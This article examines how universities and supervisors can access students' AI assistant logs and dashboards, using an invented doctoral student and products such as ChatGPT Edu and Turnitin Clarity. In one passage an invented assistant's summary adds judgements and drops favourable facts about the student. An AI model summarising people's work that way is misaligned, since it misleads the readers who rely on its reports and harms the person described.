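# AI feedback logs, supervision dashboards and institutional power over students

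## What are AI feedback logs and supervision dashboards?

An AI feedback log is the stored record of a student's exchanges with an AI assistant, including the prompts, answers, files, timestamps and edits. A supervision dashboard is a screen that shows students' activity or progress to a supervisor, teacher or administrator, often through AI-written summaries. Universities had dashboards of grades, logins and page views before they had AI assistants. Now the software that stores a student's conversation can also summarize it for someone else.

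Students use AI assistants heavily. *A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK-based study in which 66% of doctoral candidates had used AI tools, most often for proofreading. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which 92% of students used AI in some form, up from 66% a year earlier. Feedback logs can also record teachers' work. The teacher dashboard in *AICoFe* (2026) keeps a history of all feedback sent to each student, including how much of the text came from each of three language models and how much the teacher rewrote it.

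The readers who matter most are supervisors and the institution. A supervisor is anyone who guides and judges a student's work, from a doctoral adviser to the teacher of a single course. The institution is the school or university as an organisation, including its administrators and its graduate office, which sets the rules for doctoral candidates and follows their progress.

### A month with a writing assistant

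In this invented example, Ruta is a second-year doctoral student in epidemiology who studies asthma in 312 schoolchildren. Her university gives her a writing assistant with the layout that Susnjak and colleagues propose in a blueprint, which they published without a trial. In their design, a private store holds the student's documents, rolling summaries and timestamps. Supervisors see summaries for their own students only, and the graduate office sees only combined figures that students have consented to share. The student decides when to send a summary and can edit or delete what the store holds. Ruta's university has kept the three layers but removed the student's controls, so her supervisor receives a summary every month whether or not Ruta agrees.

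At 11:40 one night in the first week, Ruta asks for an explanation of random effects for someone who has never taken statistics. She has taken two statistics courses, one of them from her supervisor. She asks four more times from different angles and understands after the fifth answer. In the second week she pastes in her supervisor's margin comment, "not yet a contribution", and asks whether he means the chapter or the whole thesis. In the third week she discovers that she has counted eleven children twice, asks how to remove the duplicates, reruns her model, and finds that the result hardly changes. Late one night in the fourth week she asks whether people who leave a doctorate in the second year regret it. The next morning she writes 1,900 words of her methods chapter.

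The log now holds 23 conversations. Unlike a question to a friend over lunch, each one is stored permanently, in order and with exact times. The log leaves out what Ruta did away from the keyboard, including the afternoon when a colleague went through her corrected data with her. Nobody has inferred anything from it yet. A person who can read the exact words has transcript access. A person who can see only that Ruta held 23 conversations, mostly after ten at night and all in her methods project, has metadata, which means facts about use other than its content. Even from metadata, people may guess that she sleeps badly or has left the chapter late.

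The assistant then writes a session summary of each conversation, which stands in place of the transcript, and condenses the 23 summaries into one paragraph: "Ruta sought repeated help with basic statistical concepts. She corrected a data error and made progress on the methods chapter. She expressed doubts about continuing." A fair-minded reader of the log could defend each of these sentences, but "repeated" and "basic" are judgements that the assistant added when summarising. It left out the fifth answer, which was the one that worked, and the fact that Ruta found the data error herself. It inferred her doubts about continuing from a question about other people.

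The supervisor's dashboard reduces the paragraph to one line: methods chapter 60%, concept support high, wellbeing check-in suggested. The amber dot beside it is a risk flag, an automatic mark that a student may be struggling, over-relying on AI or breaking a rule. The line adds a comparison, since "high" means high relative to the supervisor's other students. It omits the corrected data error, probably the month's best evidence that Ruta is a careful researcher, because the dashboard has no column for such things. Jones (2022), in *The Datafied Student*, a policy brief on university data, uses the sociological term "data double" for profiles of this kind, a second self that an institution assembles from data and then acts on. Jones adds that students are mostly unaware that such dashboards exist.

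The graduate office receives totals for epidemiology, without Ruta's name, showing nine doctoral students, seven active users and one amber rating. But in a group of nine, an administrator who has heard that somebody in epidemiology is having a hard year can easily identify her.

An insight flow is the route by which something inferred from a student's log reaches another person. In Ruta's case, her supervisor may mention the amber dot to a colleague on her progress committee, or remember the dot but forget the reason for it when a fellowship panel asks him for a reference. He may just as easily phone her, ask how she is, and explain his note in the margin. Ruta cannot find out whether he looked at all, because her university keeps no access record, a log of who viewed a student's data, when, and for what stated reason.

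### What a supervisor decides about a student

How much the amber dot can affect Ruta depends on the power her supervisor already has over her. He approves her work at each stage and has a large say in when she may submit. Supervisors often also control access to funding, co-authorship, networks and references, as Times Higher Education's *No-fault divorces needed when PhD supervision turns toxic* points out, and some also hold formal leadership posts. References still matter after the degree is over. For doctoral researchers on an employment contract, the scientific supervisor is in most cases also the employer, according to an article in Elephant in the Lab, an online journal about research. The same person therefore decides on contract extensions and on the quality of the science.

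There are good reasons for most of these powers. Somebody has to judge whether a thesis is good enough, and the person who knows the work best is an obvious choice. These powers still create a power asymmetry, where one side can grade, fund, recommend or exclude the other, who cannot do the same in return. Ruta does not grade her supervisor, and she has no dashboard of the questions he asks his own AI assistant. She can complain, change supervisors or leave, but each of these is harder on her than on him.

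Jones describes the same imbalance between students and the whole institution. Students must use the tools that the university picks. Their main remaining choice is whether to stay, and those tied to one town by a job or family can hardly leave. Misuse of such a position is hard to see from outside. A paper covered in Times Higher Education's *‘Subtle but persistent’ power abuse in academia ‘evades sanction’* found that procedures that wait for someone to report an incident tend to miss this misuse. Susnjak and colleagues, who favour AI assistance, rate the severity of power asymmetry at three out of three. They rate an assistant's potential to reduce it at one out of three, and the risk that trying would cause new harm as high.

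### How a conversation differs from a page view

Learning platforms have stored data about students for years, mostly page views that record which device fetched which file and when. These records can be weak evidence of what a student did, as a case at Dartmouth College's medical school shows. In March 2021 the school accused students of opening course materials during remote exams, based on activity logs from Canvas, its learning platform. The digital rights group EFF (2021) examined logs from the case and found no way to tell whether a student had opened a file on purpose or a phone had refreshed the page automatically. Canvas's own documentation warns against using the data for high-stakes decisions about individual users. The school charged seventeen students and later dropped the charges, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 302*.

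A conversation log mostly removes that doubt, because a phone does not send questions about random effects by itself. It is also far more detailed. A page-view log of Ruta's first evening would contain one 31-minute visit to a statistics page, while her conversation log contains the misunderstanding she started with, the four explanations that failed, and the point at which she understood the idea. It records her half-formed ideas, mistakes and worries in the order she had them. Until recently, a supervisor would have seen these only if Ruta chose to bring them to a meeting.

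Richer records can still be ambiguous. People ask an assistant simple questions to check whether it is reliable, argue positions they do not hold, or ask on behalf of a friend. A prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a student knows or believes, but it looks like strong evidence because the words are the student's own.

Another argument, which Jones takes from the legal scholar Neil Richards, is that thinking in progress deserves more protection than finished work. Richards holds that people need freedom from surveillance while they are "generating ideas and forming beliefs". In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI tutoring. They argue that students who know that everything they write may be stored and analysed may stop learning by trial and error, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure this effect.

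### Surveillance, implicit surveillance, function creep and the chilling effect

Surveillance is the sustained, purposeful watching of people by someone who may act on what they see. For example, a store guard watches shoppers on monitors, and the shoppers know roughly why.

Implicit surveillance is observation that happens through a tool meant for something else, such as feedback, without anybody announcing it as monitoring. For example, a parent who shares a streaming account with a teenager might see from the recently played episodes that the teenager was awake at two in the morning, though nobody set out to watch the teenager. Ruta is in much the same position, since she opened the assistant to learn statistics.

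Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, as when an office installs door cards for security and a manager later uses the entry records to see who comes in late. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in a definition cited in an essay from the AI Now Institute, calls it "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data system properly does. The essay treats such repurposing as normal for algorithmic systems, because the ability to add new uses is one of their core features. Dartmouth, for example, used Canvas to deliver lectures and class materials, then searched a year of Canvas logs for evidence of misconduct.

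The chilling effect is people's tendency to avoid lawful and useful acts, such as asking a basic question, because somebody may be watching them. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship, Surveillance and New Technology*, Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar at York University in Canada, gives the example of an aeroplane passenger who shifts in the seat or moves after noticing a neighbour reading over their shoulder. Some of this caution is deliberate, but Penney thinks that much of it is not, and that people conform under observation without noticing. In his account, the effect is stronger when people are observed, when they are uncertain about the rules or the data, when a threat targets them personally, and when whoever is watching has power and authority. A dashboard line with Ruta's name on it, which her supervisor may or may not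 open, seems to combine all four. However, Penney's own studies used Wikipedia traffic and Google searches, so they don't show whether students react in the same way to people reading their AI conversations.

### The panopticon and contextual integrity

The panopticon is a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed, with a ring of backlit cells around a central tower. Prisoners can always see the tower, but blinds hide whether a guard is inside. Foucault (2008), in *“Panopticism” from Discipline & Punish*, reprinted from his 1975 book, treats the building as a model of how modern institutions govern, and includes schoolchildren among the people it could hold. He argues that the guard hardly needs to be there, because people who know they could be observed at any moment correct their own conduct. Ruta is freer than a prisoner, since she can close the window and ask a friend. She is more exposed in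 one respect, because the logs keep a record of her past work, while a guard in the tower could not look back at what a prisoner did last March.

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, who introduced it to legal scholars in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Privacy therefore requires that information flow appropriately, not that it stay secret, so a supervisor who learns that a chapter is late has breached nothing. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five features: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes. When Ruta's midnight question becomes an amber dot, only the subject stays the same. The software replaces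 her as sender, the recipient is now a man who will judge her thesis, the question has become a rating, and a transfer she began herself has become automatic. Nissenbaum also asks whether the norms that suit raw data still suit what somebody infers from it, a question that applies when "what is a random effect?" is turned into "concept support high".

Under contextual integrity, a new flow of information that breaks an old norm may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral values. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), objects that this leaves too much open to argument, and predicts that in court it would favour the party with more money and practice, usually a company. A university has the same advantage over Ruta. It can describe almost any dashboard as a service to education, and it writes the policy in which that description appears.

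## Who can read a student's AI conversations today?

Ruta's assistant is invented, and the products universities use in late 2026 divide access differently. If she used ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to universities, her supervisor would see none of her conversations unless she shared them, but a few people who run the system could obtain them in full. If she wrote a course essay in Turnitin Clarity, the teacher grading it could read her whole exchange with the AI.

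Who can read a student's AI chats depends on what the software permits, who holds the permission, and what the university allows that person to do with it. When asked about the software, several universities describe their own rules instead. A student who reads that nobody can see her chats therefore can't tell whether the university is unable to read them or has decided not to.

### Administrators of managed accounts

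A managed account is one that an organisation controls, normally through its email addresses. In *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, OpenAI tells account holders that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete the account's data. This covers prompts, uploaded files, answers, conversation history and metadata such as sign-ins and devices. How much an administrator can access depends on the organisation's settings and the law. The administrator can also agree to let OpenAI use the data to improve its models. While a student is signed in to such an account, the university's agreement with OpenAI applies instead of OpenAI's public privacy policy, and students have to ask their administrator for a copy of that agreement.

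A university using ChatGPT Edu accesses conversations through the Compliance Platform, an interface that sends records to the university's tools for legal searches, leak prevention and security monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages. Ordinary administrators can grant access only to narrower logs, such as sign-ins. The owner therefore controls how many people can read transcripts, and that number may be very small.

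OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. The university's retention rules then apply to the downloaded copies. A student who deletes a conversation from her history does not delete any copy the university has already downloaded.

In October 2026 OpenAI added locked chats, which open only with a four-digit PIN or the device's own authentication (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*). Locking a chat keeps it out of the ordinary history and search, but its messages still go into the compliance logs. If Ruta locked her question about leaving the doctorate, she would hide it from a friend who borrowed her laptop, but not from the university.

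Other companies build tools on these logs. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, describes a product that collects prompts, answers and the contents of uploaded files, scans each item, and shows the results on a dashboard where the viewer can open individual findings. A university could therefore have a dashboard of conversation content even if OpenAI doesn't supply one. Worklytics, which sells workplace analytics, reports that OpenAI tells customers not to use the compliance interface as a productivity dashboard or to judge individual performance. However, a customer with a key that can fetch messages for a lawsuit can also use it to fetch them for a performance review. OpenAI logs every authenticated request to the interface for security and compliance, which creates a partial record of access, but its documentation describes no way for students to see that record.

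A student's older conversations can also come under the university's control. When a university verifies its email domain, OpenAI may require people with personal accounts on that domain to move them into the managed workspace or deactivate them. Since 23 October 2026, they have had seven days to prepare, during which they can export a copy of their chats. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT EDU FAQ* states that the personal chat history attached to a user's university address will move and that the user cannot take it back out. The university advises users to review their personal chats first. Someone who signed up with a university address years ago may find that questions she asked privately are now in an account her university administers.

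### The wording that changed in May 2026

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares versions of company policies, detected a change to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page on 28 May 2026. The old text read "only end users can view their conversations". Under the new text, workspace administrators can also view, access, export and delete them. OpenAI also replaced a sentence that let each user decide whether to keep conversations with one that gave administrators control over how long the workspace's data is kept. Finally, it widened the exception to its 30-day deletion rule. It could previously keep deleted conversations for longer only when the law required it, but can now also do so when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or another party from harm.

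The change almost certainly concerns a different product rather than a loss of student privacy. OpenAI's page has separate sections for different plans, and the old sentences match the rules for ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller organisations that OpenAI later renamed ChatGPT Business. According to Usercentrics' *OpenAI ChatGPT privacy policy*, a guide for companies, Team users could choose whether to save their chats, while Enterprise administrators already controlled retention. In the OpenAI forum thread *Can the ChatGPT team admin see the private chats of the employees*, a Team administrator reported being unable to see anyone's chats and added that an option to audit them would be nice.

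ChatGPT Edu already had different terms in November 2024. That month, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) copied OpenAI's answer for Enterprise and Edu into *Scenario*, a worksheet for a fictional charity. Administrators could access "an audit log of conversations" through the compliance interface. They had therefore been able to read the conversations of students on Edu accounts for at least eighteen months when the Business wording changed.

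OpenAI's notice on managed accounts now lists Business among the plans whose administrators may access conversations. How they would do so is less clear. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that members do not automatically see each other's chats and that administrators cannot read chats through usage analytics. It also says that Business workspaces have no data export and that the Compliance Platform is available only to Enterprise and Edu customers. Business administrators therefore seem to have permission to access conversations but few tools for doing so.

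When a research group buys its own plan, the professor who sets up the Business workspace for his doctoral students would normally be its administrator, so the person who approves their theses would also have the administrator's authority.

Students can't rely on the date on the enterprise privacy page to spot such changes. OpenAI still dates the page 8 January 2026, although ConductAtlas detected another edit to the retention sentence in July.

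### What universities allow

In *ChatGPT Edu*, an article for Duke University's IT office, Belgaumi writes that faculty have no access to individual students' data or ChatGPT Edu conversations. Access requires high-level approval, and looking without it could lead to termination. Belgaumi presents this as correcting a myth, and it does so for students worried about their lecturers. But the approval requirement also implies that someone at the university can authorize access.

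The Compliance Platform exists to pass stored conversations from OpenAI to the customer, so where they are stored does not settle who can read them. In another post from Duke, on a site about AI, the writer reasons that nobody at Duke will look at the data because OpenAI stores it, not the university. Duke's approval rule protects its students far better than the location of the data does.

The University of Colorado Boulder makes a similar promise in two versions. On its data transparency page, *ChatGPT Edu*, the university tells users that it "cannot see individual conversations". Its FAQ describes a rule with exceptions. Staff and faculty cannot view chats except when necessary for legal or compliance purposes, in which case IT security staff may be asked to obtain specific data from OpenAI.

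Colorado is unusually open about the metadata it does collect. It publishes a field-by-field list, which includes each user's name, email address, department and groups, first and last days of activity, number of messages sent, number of projects, and rank by message volume. The university keeps a rolling 90 days of this data and says the purpose is to understand adoption and fix faults. Students there can find out what metadata the university holds about them, which Ruta could not do.

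Sonoma State's *Will faculty be able to see or request to see any conversations* assures students that nobody on the campus or in the wider California State University system will be able to view their chats. The system may well have set up its workspace that way. However, OpenAI lets the owner of an Edu workspace grant access, so the promise holds only as long as the owner does not do so.

### Usage reports, departments and supervisors

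Many more people can see how much a student uses ChatGPT than can read what she writes. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists owners, administrators and analytics viewers as the people who can see usage data. A university could make a dean or a graduate office an analytics viewer without letting them change settings.

These people can export a spreadsheet with one row per user. Each row has much the same fields as Colorado's list, including how many messages the user sent to each model and in each project, but no message text or file contents. OpenAI calls its analytics aggregated, but in this spreadsheet that means only that the software has added up each person's messages and listed the total next to their name.

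A second export covers projects, the folders in which users group related chats. It lists each project's name, description and creator's email address. Students name their own projects, so one called "Complaint about my supervisor" would appear under that title even though the export contains no conversations.

OpenAI takes more care with Task insights, which sorts conversations by task type and topic and shows the pattern for the whole workspace. The feature is on by default, except in workspaces that keep their data in the EU, where the owner has to switch it on. It hides individual activity, and its chart leaves out any group with fewer than ten members, so Ruta's nine doctoral students in epidemiology would not appear. But anyone who can open the chart can usually also export the spreadsheet by user, which lists all nine students by name with their message counts.

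Message counts are poor evidence about a student's work. A student may rank high because they spent a month debugging code, proofread a long chapter or relied heavily on the assistant, and the spreadsheet would show much the same number in each case. As with Ruta's amber dot, viewers would be tempted to supply the explanation themselves.

A supervisor can see these reports only by holding one of the listed roles, as the head of a department or computing service might, or by getting the file from someone who does. In September 2026 OpenAI began letting Enterprise owners name group managers, who can receive analytics for their own groups. It announced this for Enterprise only. If it extended the feature to Edu, heads of research groups would be the obvious candidates for group manager.

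### Teachers and Turnitin Clarity

Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks, offers an add-on called Clarity, in which students write their assignments in an online editor with an AI assistant beside the text. The instructor decides for each assignment whether to switch the assistant on and how much help it may give. By default it asks questions and gives feedback, and the instructor can also allow outlining or sentence-level rewrites. According to Turnitin's instructor guide, a student can send up to 250 messages and attach passages of up to 1,000 characters from the draft.

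After the due date, a tab with the student's AI activity appears beside the essay. It opens with an AI-written summary of how the student used the assistant, and a button leads to the full chat history. The tab also sorts the conversation into themes that follow the stages of writing: getting started, drafting, researching, reflecting and proofreading. Anything else goes under "Other". Turnitin's examples of this category include off-topic requests, administrative questions and "emotional expressions". If a student told the assistant that she could not cope, the software would probably file the message there, where the teacher grading her essay could read it.

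A banner in Turnitin's chat reminds students that instructors will have access to the entire history once they submit, so the surveillance is open rather than implicit. Students can choose not to use the assistant, but if they use it, they cannot keep the conversation private.

Turnitin also warns instructors that the summary and themes may contain mistakes or omissions and should not be their only source of truth. Unlike Ruta's supervisor, a teacher using Clarity can check them against the transcript, but this takes time. A class of 30 could send up to 7,500 messages for a single assignment, and the assistant would answer each one. Few classes will come near that limit, but a teacher with several classes has good reason to read only the summary.

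The record also has gaps. When a student accepts a suggestion from Clarity's spelling or grammar check, the report shows the change as ordinary writing. Clarity does not record conversations with other assistants, so a student who asks awkward questions elsewhere has a less embarrassing log than one who asks them in Clarity.

UCLA, which piloted Clarity from winter to spring 2026, offered instructors a sample syllabus paragraph about the tool. It mentions revision history, typed and pasted text and active writing time, but not the chat history. It also tells students that the tool's only purpose is to give instructors insight into how students' writing develops, while UCLA's description for instructors includes "integrity insights" for each submission. A student who pastes in her own notes might reasonably want to know which purpose her teacher has in mind.

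Some vendors don't show teachers students' exact conversations. Nectir, which supplies course assistants to colleges, shows instructors the general themes a class asks about, but no individual chats. *Watching Students Think* (Ghai, 2026), an article on the company's own site, describes how Adoria Williams, head librarian at Merritt College in Oakland, read the chats by requiring her students to use the assistant, export their conversations and submit them with the assignment. She could then see how a student who began the term by asking "is this good?" was defending a research question by the end.

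Williams did this openly and for a teaching purpose. Her case still shows that software limits on who can read a conversation do little when a teacher can require students to hand it in, and the research prototypes that hide transcripts face the same problem. A student could edit or omit an awkward exchange before uploading it, but could hardly refuse to hand anything in.

### Classmates and colleagues

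Classmates normally see only the conversations that a student shares with them, but metadata has sometimes been visible to more people. In March, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers’ project metadata across universities* that Luc Rocher, an associate professor at Oxford, had found an example in Codex Cloud Environments. This part of ChatGPT Edu lets users connect the assistant to repositories, the online folders where programmers and researchers keep code and drafts. At several universities, thousands of colleagues could see the names of repositories that other people had connected, including private ones, but could not open the files.

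Rocher could also see how many times a person had used ChatGPT on a project and when those conversations had begun. From this he worked out that an Oxford student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, which the student confirmed when asked. One correct guess does not show how often such guesses succeed, and Rocher is better at this than most people. But he needed no special role and no message text, only the project's name and the times of its conversations. A rival in the same department could have used the same information to learn that a paper was coming.

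Stokel-Walker traces the exposure to a misunderstanding of what users were sharing. Rocher reported it to Oxford and OpenAI, and went to the press after finding both responses inadequate. Another Oxford researcher, speaking anonymously, was worried by how many people could see others' behaviour, but granted that the exposure was internal and limited in depth, and suspected that this was why the data protection team had reacted slowly. Internal readers may matter more to a student than strangers, though, because they include her examiners and the people competing with her for posts.

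### Vendors and intruders

The companies that run the assistants also have some access. In the answer that Davis Wright Tremaine copied in 2024, OpenAI said its employees could access Enterprise and Edu conversations only to resolve incidents, recover chats with the user's permission, and meet legal requirements. It also reserved the right to run automated classifiers over customers' data. Turnitin tells students that it may use their session data to improve its assistant, but that it does not sell personal data or use it for advertising. A university that connects its logs to an outside monitoring product gives another company access.

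Central storage also means that one break-in can reach students at thousands of institutions, however strict each institution's own access rules are. *What Canvas knows about you* (2026), an article in The Daily Nexus, the student newspaper of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into Instructure in May 2026 and took some 275 million records belonging to around 8,800 institutions. Instructure runs Canvas, the platform that Dartmouth had searched. The theft is not evidence that AI conversations are easy to steal.

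Each copy of students' AI conversations adds to the risk of theft. A university creates another copy to secure when it downloads its compliance logs to keep them beyond 30 days or sends them to a vendor's dashboard. Duke's threat of termination would deter a curious employee, but not a thief. Short retention protects students even when every other safeguard fails, because a thief can only take what the university and its vendors have kept.

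### Products, viewers and defaults

| Product | Viewer | Content seen | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu, conversations | Classmates, teachers, supervisors | Only chats that the student shares | Private |
| ChatGPT Edu, Compliance Platform | Workspace owner and anyone the owner authorises | Full messages, including locked chats | No access to messages until an owner grants it |
| ChatGPT Edu, usage reports | Owners, administrators, analytics viewers | Names, message counts and ranks; project names and descriptions; no message text | Available to these roles |
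| ChatGPT Edu, Task insights | Administrators and owners | Types of task and topics across the workspace, without individual activity | On; off where the workspace keeps its data in the EU |
| Codex Cloud Environments in ChatGPT Edu, as Rocher found them in March 2026 | Thousands of colleagues at the same university | Repository names, number of interactions, start times | Depended on a sharing setting that users misunderstood |
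| ChatGPT Business | Workspace administrators | Conversations, under the terms since May 2026 | Members do not see each other's chats automatically |
| Turnitin Clarity | Course instructor | AI summary, themes and full chat history | Assistant optional for each assignment; if the instructor enables it, the chat is readable after the due date |
| Nectir | Course instructor | Themes for the whole class | Exact chats hidden unless students hand them in |

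## Does institutional access help students or add to power over them?

A line such as "concept support high" can help a student or add to the institution's power over them, depending on what the supervisor does with it. Researchers have studied how supervisors use such information mostly with older dashboards of grades and page views, so their findings apply to AI conversations only by inference.

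### The case for letting staff look

Access can get students help sooner. Ruta asked about random effects five times in one night, and without the log her supervisor might not notice she is struggling until he reads the finished chapter, when a mistake could set her back months. For *Learning Analytics and the Empowerment Paradox*, Clark (2025) interviewed 19 students and staff at seven UK universities about learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data on how students study. One student had received little help at college, but at university someone from student support got in touch after the student's recorded activity fell. The student had not known that staff could see this, but found the contact helpful: "It made me feel noticed."

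Some students want more of this attention. Tsai, Perrotta and Gašević (2020), in *Empowering learners with personalised learning approaches?*, held focus groups with 26 students and 18 teaching staff at one UK university. An autistic student described being lonely for a year and a half, overwhelmed by general information and unable to tell which parts were useful. Such a student may never ask for help during the degree, so a university that waits to be asked may never provide it.

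A department could also use logs to decide what to teach. If five of the nine epidemiology students asked their AI assistants about random effects in the same month, a two-hour workshop would probably help them more than working through the topic alone. The lecturer would need only the count, not names or transcripts.

Universities also have to protect the value of their degrees. A log would reveal some kinds of misuse, such as a request for a complete chapter that later appears in the thesis. It could also clear a student. If an examiner accused Ruta of tampering with her data because her sample had shrunk by eleven children, her log would show when she found and removed the duplicates.

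A university's duty of care may require someone to read students' AI logs. *Perceived abusive supervision and mental health among Chinese graduate students* cites a global survey in which 39% of graduate students reported moderate to severe depression and 41% reported moderate to severe anxiety, about six times the rates in other populations. Some of these students will tell an AI assistant things they have told nobody else. A university that stored such a message but decided that no one would respond to it would struggle to defend that decision if the student came to harm.

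A log might also be evidence against a supervisor. *Identifying the underlying challenges that face doctoral education in chemistry* describes little or no oversight of doctoral advisers in the United States, and one participant complained that professors each run their "own little fiefdom" and leave their colleagues' alone. In *Narratives of quitting and quests for teaching reform*, Chinese doctoral students complained of supervisors who controlled every step and of supervisors who were absent. Absence is hard to prove because it leaves little evidence. A student could show a committee a dated log of her asking an AI assistant, month after month, for the guidance her supervisor never gave.

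### What early-alert dashboards have achieved

For nearly two decades, universities have tried to help students earlier by using early-alert dashboards, which mark those who seem likely to fail or drop out. Purdue University in Indiana piloted one of the first, Course Signals, in 2007. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) describes how the software combined a student's grades, academic history, demographic characteristics and activity on the learning platform. It then showed a red, yellow or green signal on the course page and prompted the lecturer to contact the student. Purdue reported that students sought help more often, received fewer Ds and Fs, and were more likely to stay enrolled.

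Critics later found a flaw in the retention figures. Students who took more Course Signals courses stayed longer, but students had to stay enrolled to take more of them. Suppose 100 students each take one such course in their first year, and 20 of them then drop out for reasons the software cannot affect. Only the other 80 can take a second one the following year. Everyone with two courses would have reached the second year, while many with one course would not, even if the coloured signals had no effect.

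For *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 tutors at the Open University, a British distance-learning university with around 170,000 students, about how they used an early-alert dashboard in the 2017–2018 academic year. The dashboard marked students predicted to miss their next assignment in red and those rated likely to miss it in amber. It also showed each student's past scores and weekly clicks on the course site.

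Twenty-five of the tutors criticised the predictions, often because the software had been wrong about students they knew. Only one could name a student they thought had stayed on the course because of an alert. Nineteen thought the dashboard had helped a little and eleven thought it had not helped. Across ten courses, the count of weekly tutor visits fell from 765 in the first eleven weeks to 384 in the next block and 205 after that. The plain record of clicks was more popular than the predictions. Twenty-one tutors had used the dashboard to check something they already suspected about a student.

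These tutors volunteered, so they were probably keener than average, and Olney and colleagues infer that use among tutors generally was even lower. Other researchers at the university blamed low use on tutors' contracts, lack of time and resistance to predictions. Olney and colleagues suspect that tutors had already mostly solved the problem the dashboard addressed, since many kept their own lists of students they were worried about. Two further studies there found that students did better when their tutors used the system more. But a tutor who opens a dashboard every week may also answer emails faster and read drafts more closely, so the association does not show that the dashboard improved students' results.

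Students have been more positive about seeing the data themselves. In *Exploring critical factors of the perceived usefulness of a learning analytics dashboard*, Rets, Herodotou and colleagues (2021) showed 21 business undergraduates a version of the Open University dashboard, which until then only teachers could open. Most liked a feature that suggested what to study next and disliked a graph that compared them with similar students. None objected to the monitoring, and several wanted the university to record more, such as offline study. One was glad that distance learners were "not completely unmonitored and left in the dark".

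That is evidence against the assumption that students always resent being visible, but it comes mostly from students with little to fear. Fourteen of the 21 went on to pass with distinction, compared with 14% of the whole course, and hardly any struggling students took part. The participants were also commenting on clicks and scores, and had no reason to picture a tutor reading their conversations.

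A dashboard can make students both more confident and more anxious. *Can theory-driven learning analytics dashboard enhance human-AI collaboration in writing learning?* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group of students had a dashboard while writing with AI and another did not. Afterwards the dashboard group scored higher on confidence in their own ability (6.07 against 5.45) and use of learning strategies (5.60 against 4.92), but also on test anxiety (5.02 against 4.04). These scores measure attitudes and habits, so they don't show whether the students' grades improved.

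Rets and colleagues cite emerging evidence that students who can see their own dashboards get better grades and are more likely to stay enrolled. There is less evidence for dashboards that staff read, but universities have adopted them widely. In a 2024 survey that Clark cites, 29% of UK universities used learning analytics in at least half of their courses, and another 19% planned to introduce or pilot it within two years.

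### What the supervisor knows

The case for access depends on the viewer wanting to help and reading the record correctly. Doctoral students rely heavily on their advisers to do both. *Power-conscious ecosystems* draws on accounts from 28 US doctoral students in science and engineering who had decided to change advisers. They had experienced five forms of power, which came from the adviser's resources, the adviser's ability to help or hinder them, how others perceived the adviser, the relationship itself, and prerogative, meaning the stronger person's freedom to break ordinary rules with few consequences. A log that only the adviser can read is one more resource, and the adviser can use it without the student noticing.

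Suppose Ruta's supervisor asks in a meeting whether she is comfortable with random effects. She thinks the question is casual and says yes. He has seen "concept support high" on his dashboard, so he concludes that she is hiding a weakness. But she did understand the idea after the fifth answer, and the session summary left that out. She cannot correct him because she does not know what he has read.

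Clark found the same unequal access in UK universities. Students saw a simplified dashboard of their own activity, while staff, especially in support and leadership roles, could see whole cohorts or the entire institution. One student knew that the university collected data but was unsure why, or who was looking at it. Students in Tsai and colleagues' focus groups were equally uncertain. They had technically consented, but one said, "You have to agree to share this data otherwise you wouldn't enrol". Most of those focus groups discussed ordinary university records, and an AI feedback log would add to students' uncertainty.

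Even whether a student uses an AI assistant can be sensitive. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts and tensions of generative AI*, interviewed 20 doctoral students at an Australian university in mid-2023 and collected at least five ChatGPT histories from each. Four students reported that their supervisors viewed generative AI negatively, and two of those four said they viewed it positively themselves. Attitudes have probably softened since then. But a student in that position can normally choose when to raise the subject, and a supervision dashboard would take away that choice by showing her supervisor the dates and totals of her use.

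Ruta's supervisor can also search her record, but she has no comparable record of him to search. Two years from now, he could type "duplicate" and find the eleven children she counted twice. If he once told her in a corridor that her topic bored him, or took three months to return a chapter, no assistant summarized it. Emails and margin comments preserve some of his conduct, but they sit in separate accounts and nobody summarizes them on a dashboard.

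The lack of a record of what supervisors say matters most where no third party oversees them. *Perceived abusive supervision and mental health among Chinese graduate students* links excessive criticism and unreasonable demands to the Chinese system, which gives one supervisor full responsibility for a student without third-party oversight. In a dispute under such a system, a supervisor with transcript access would be able to quote the transcripts, while the student would have only her memory of what he said.

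### How a flag reaches the next decision

A risk flag can persist beyond the week in which it was made. The Open University's software based its predictions on age, gender, region and previous education as well as on activity and past results, and it listed a low previous score as a possible reason for a new warning. One bad assignment could therefore lower the software's prediction for the next. The dashboard that Rets and colleagues showed to students also displayed a week-by-week history of the predictions.

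One participant in that study, a 47-year-old woman from an ethnic minority, said she would be upset if the algorithm had lowered her predicted marks because of her background. One of her past predictions had been lower than the grade she received, and it made her feel that the university "doesn't believe in my ability to succeed". She finished the course with 88 out of 100. A tutor who saw only the prediction might have expected less of her and perhaps offered her less help.

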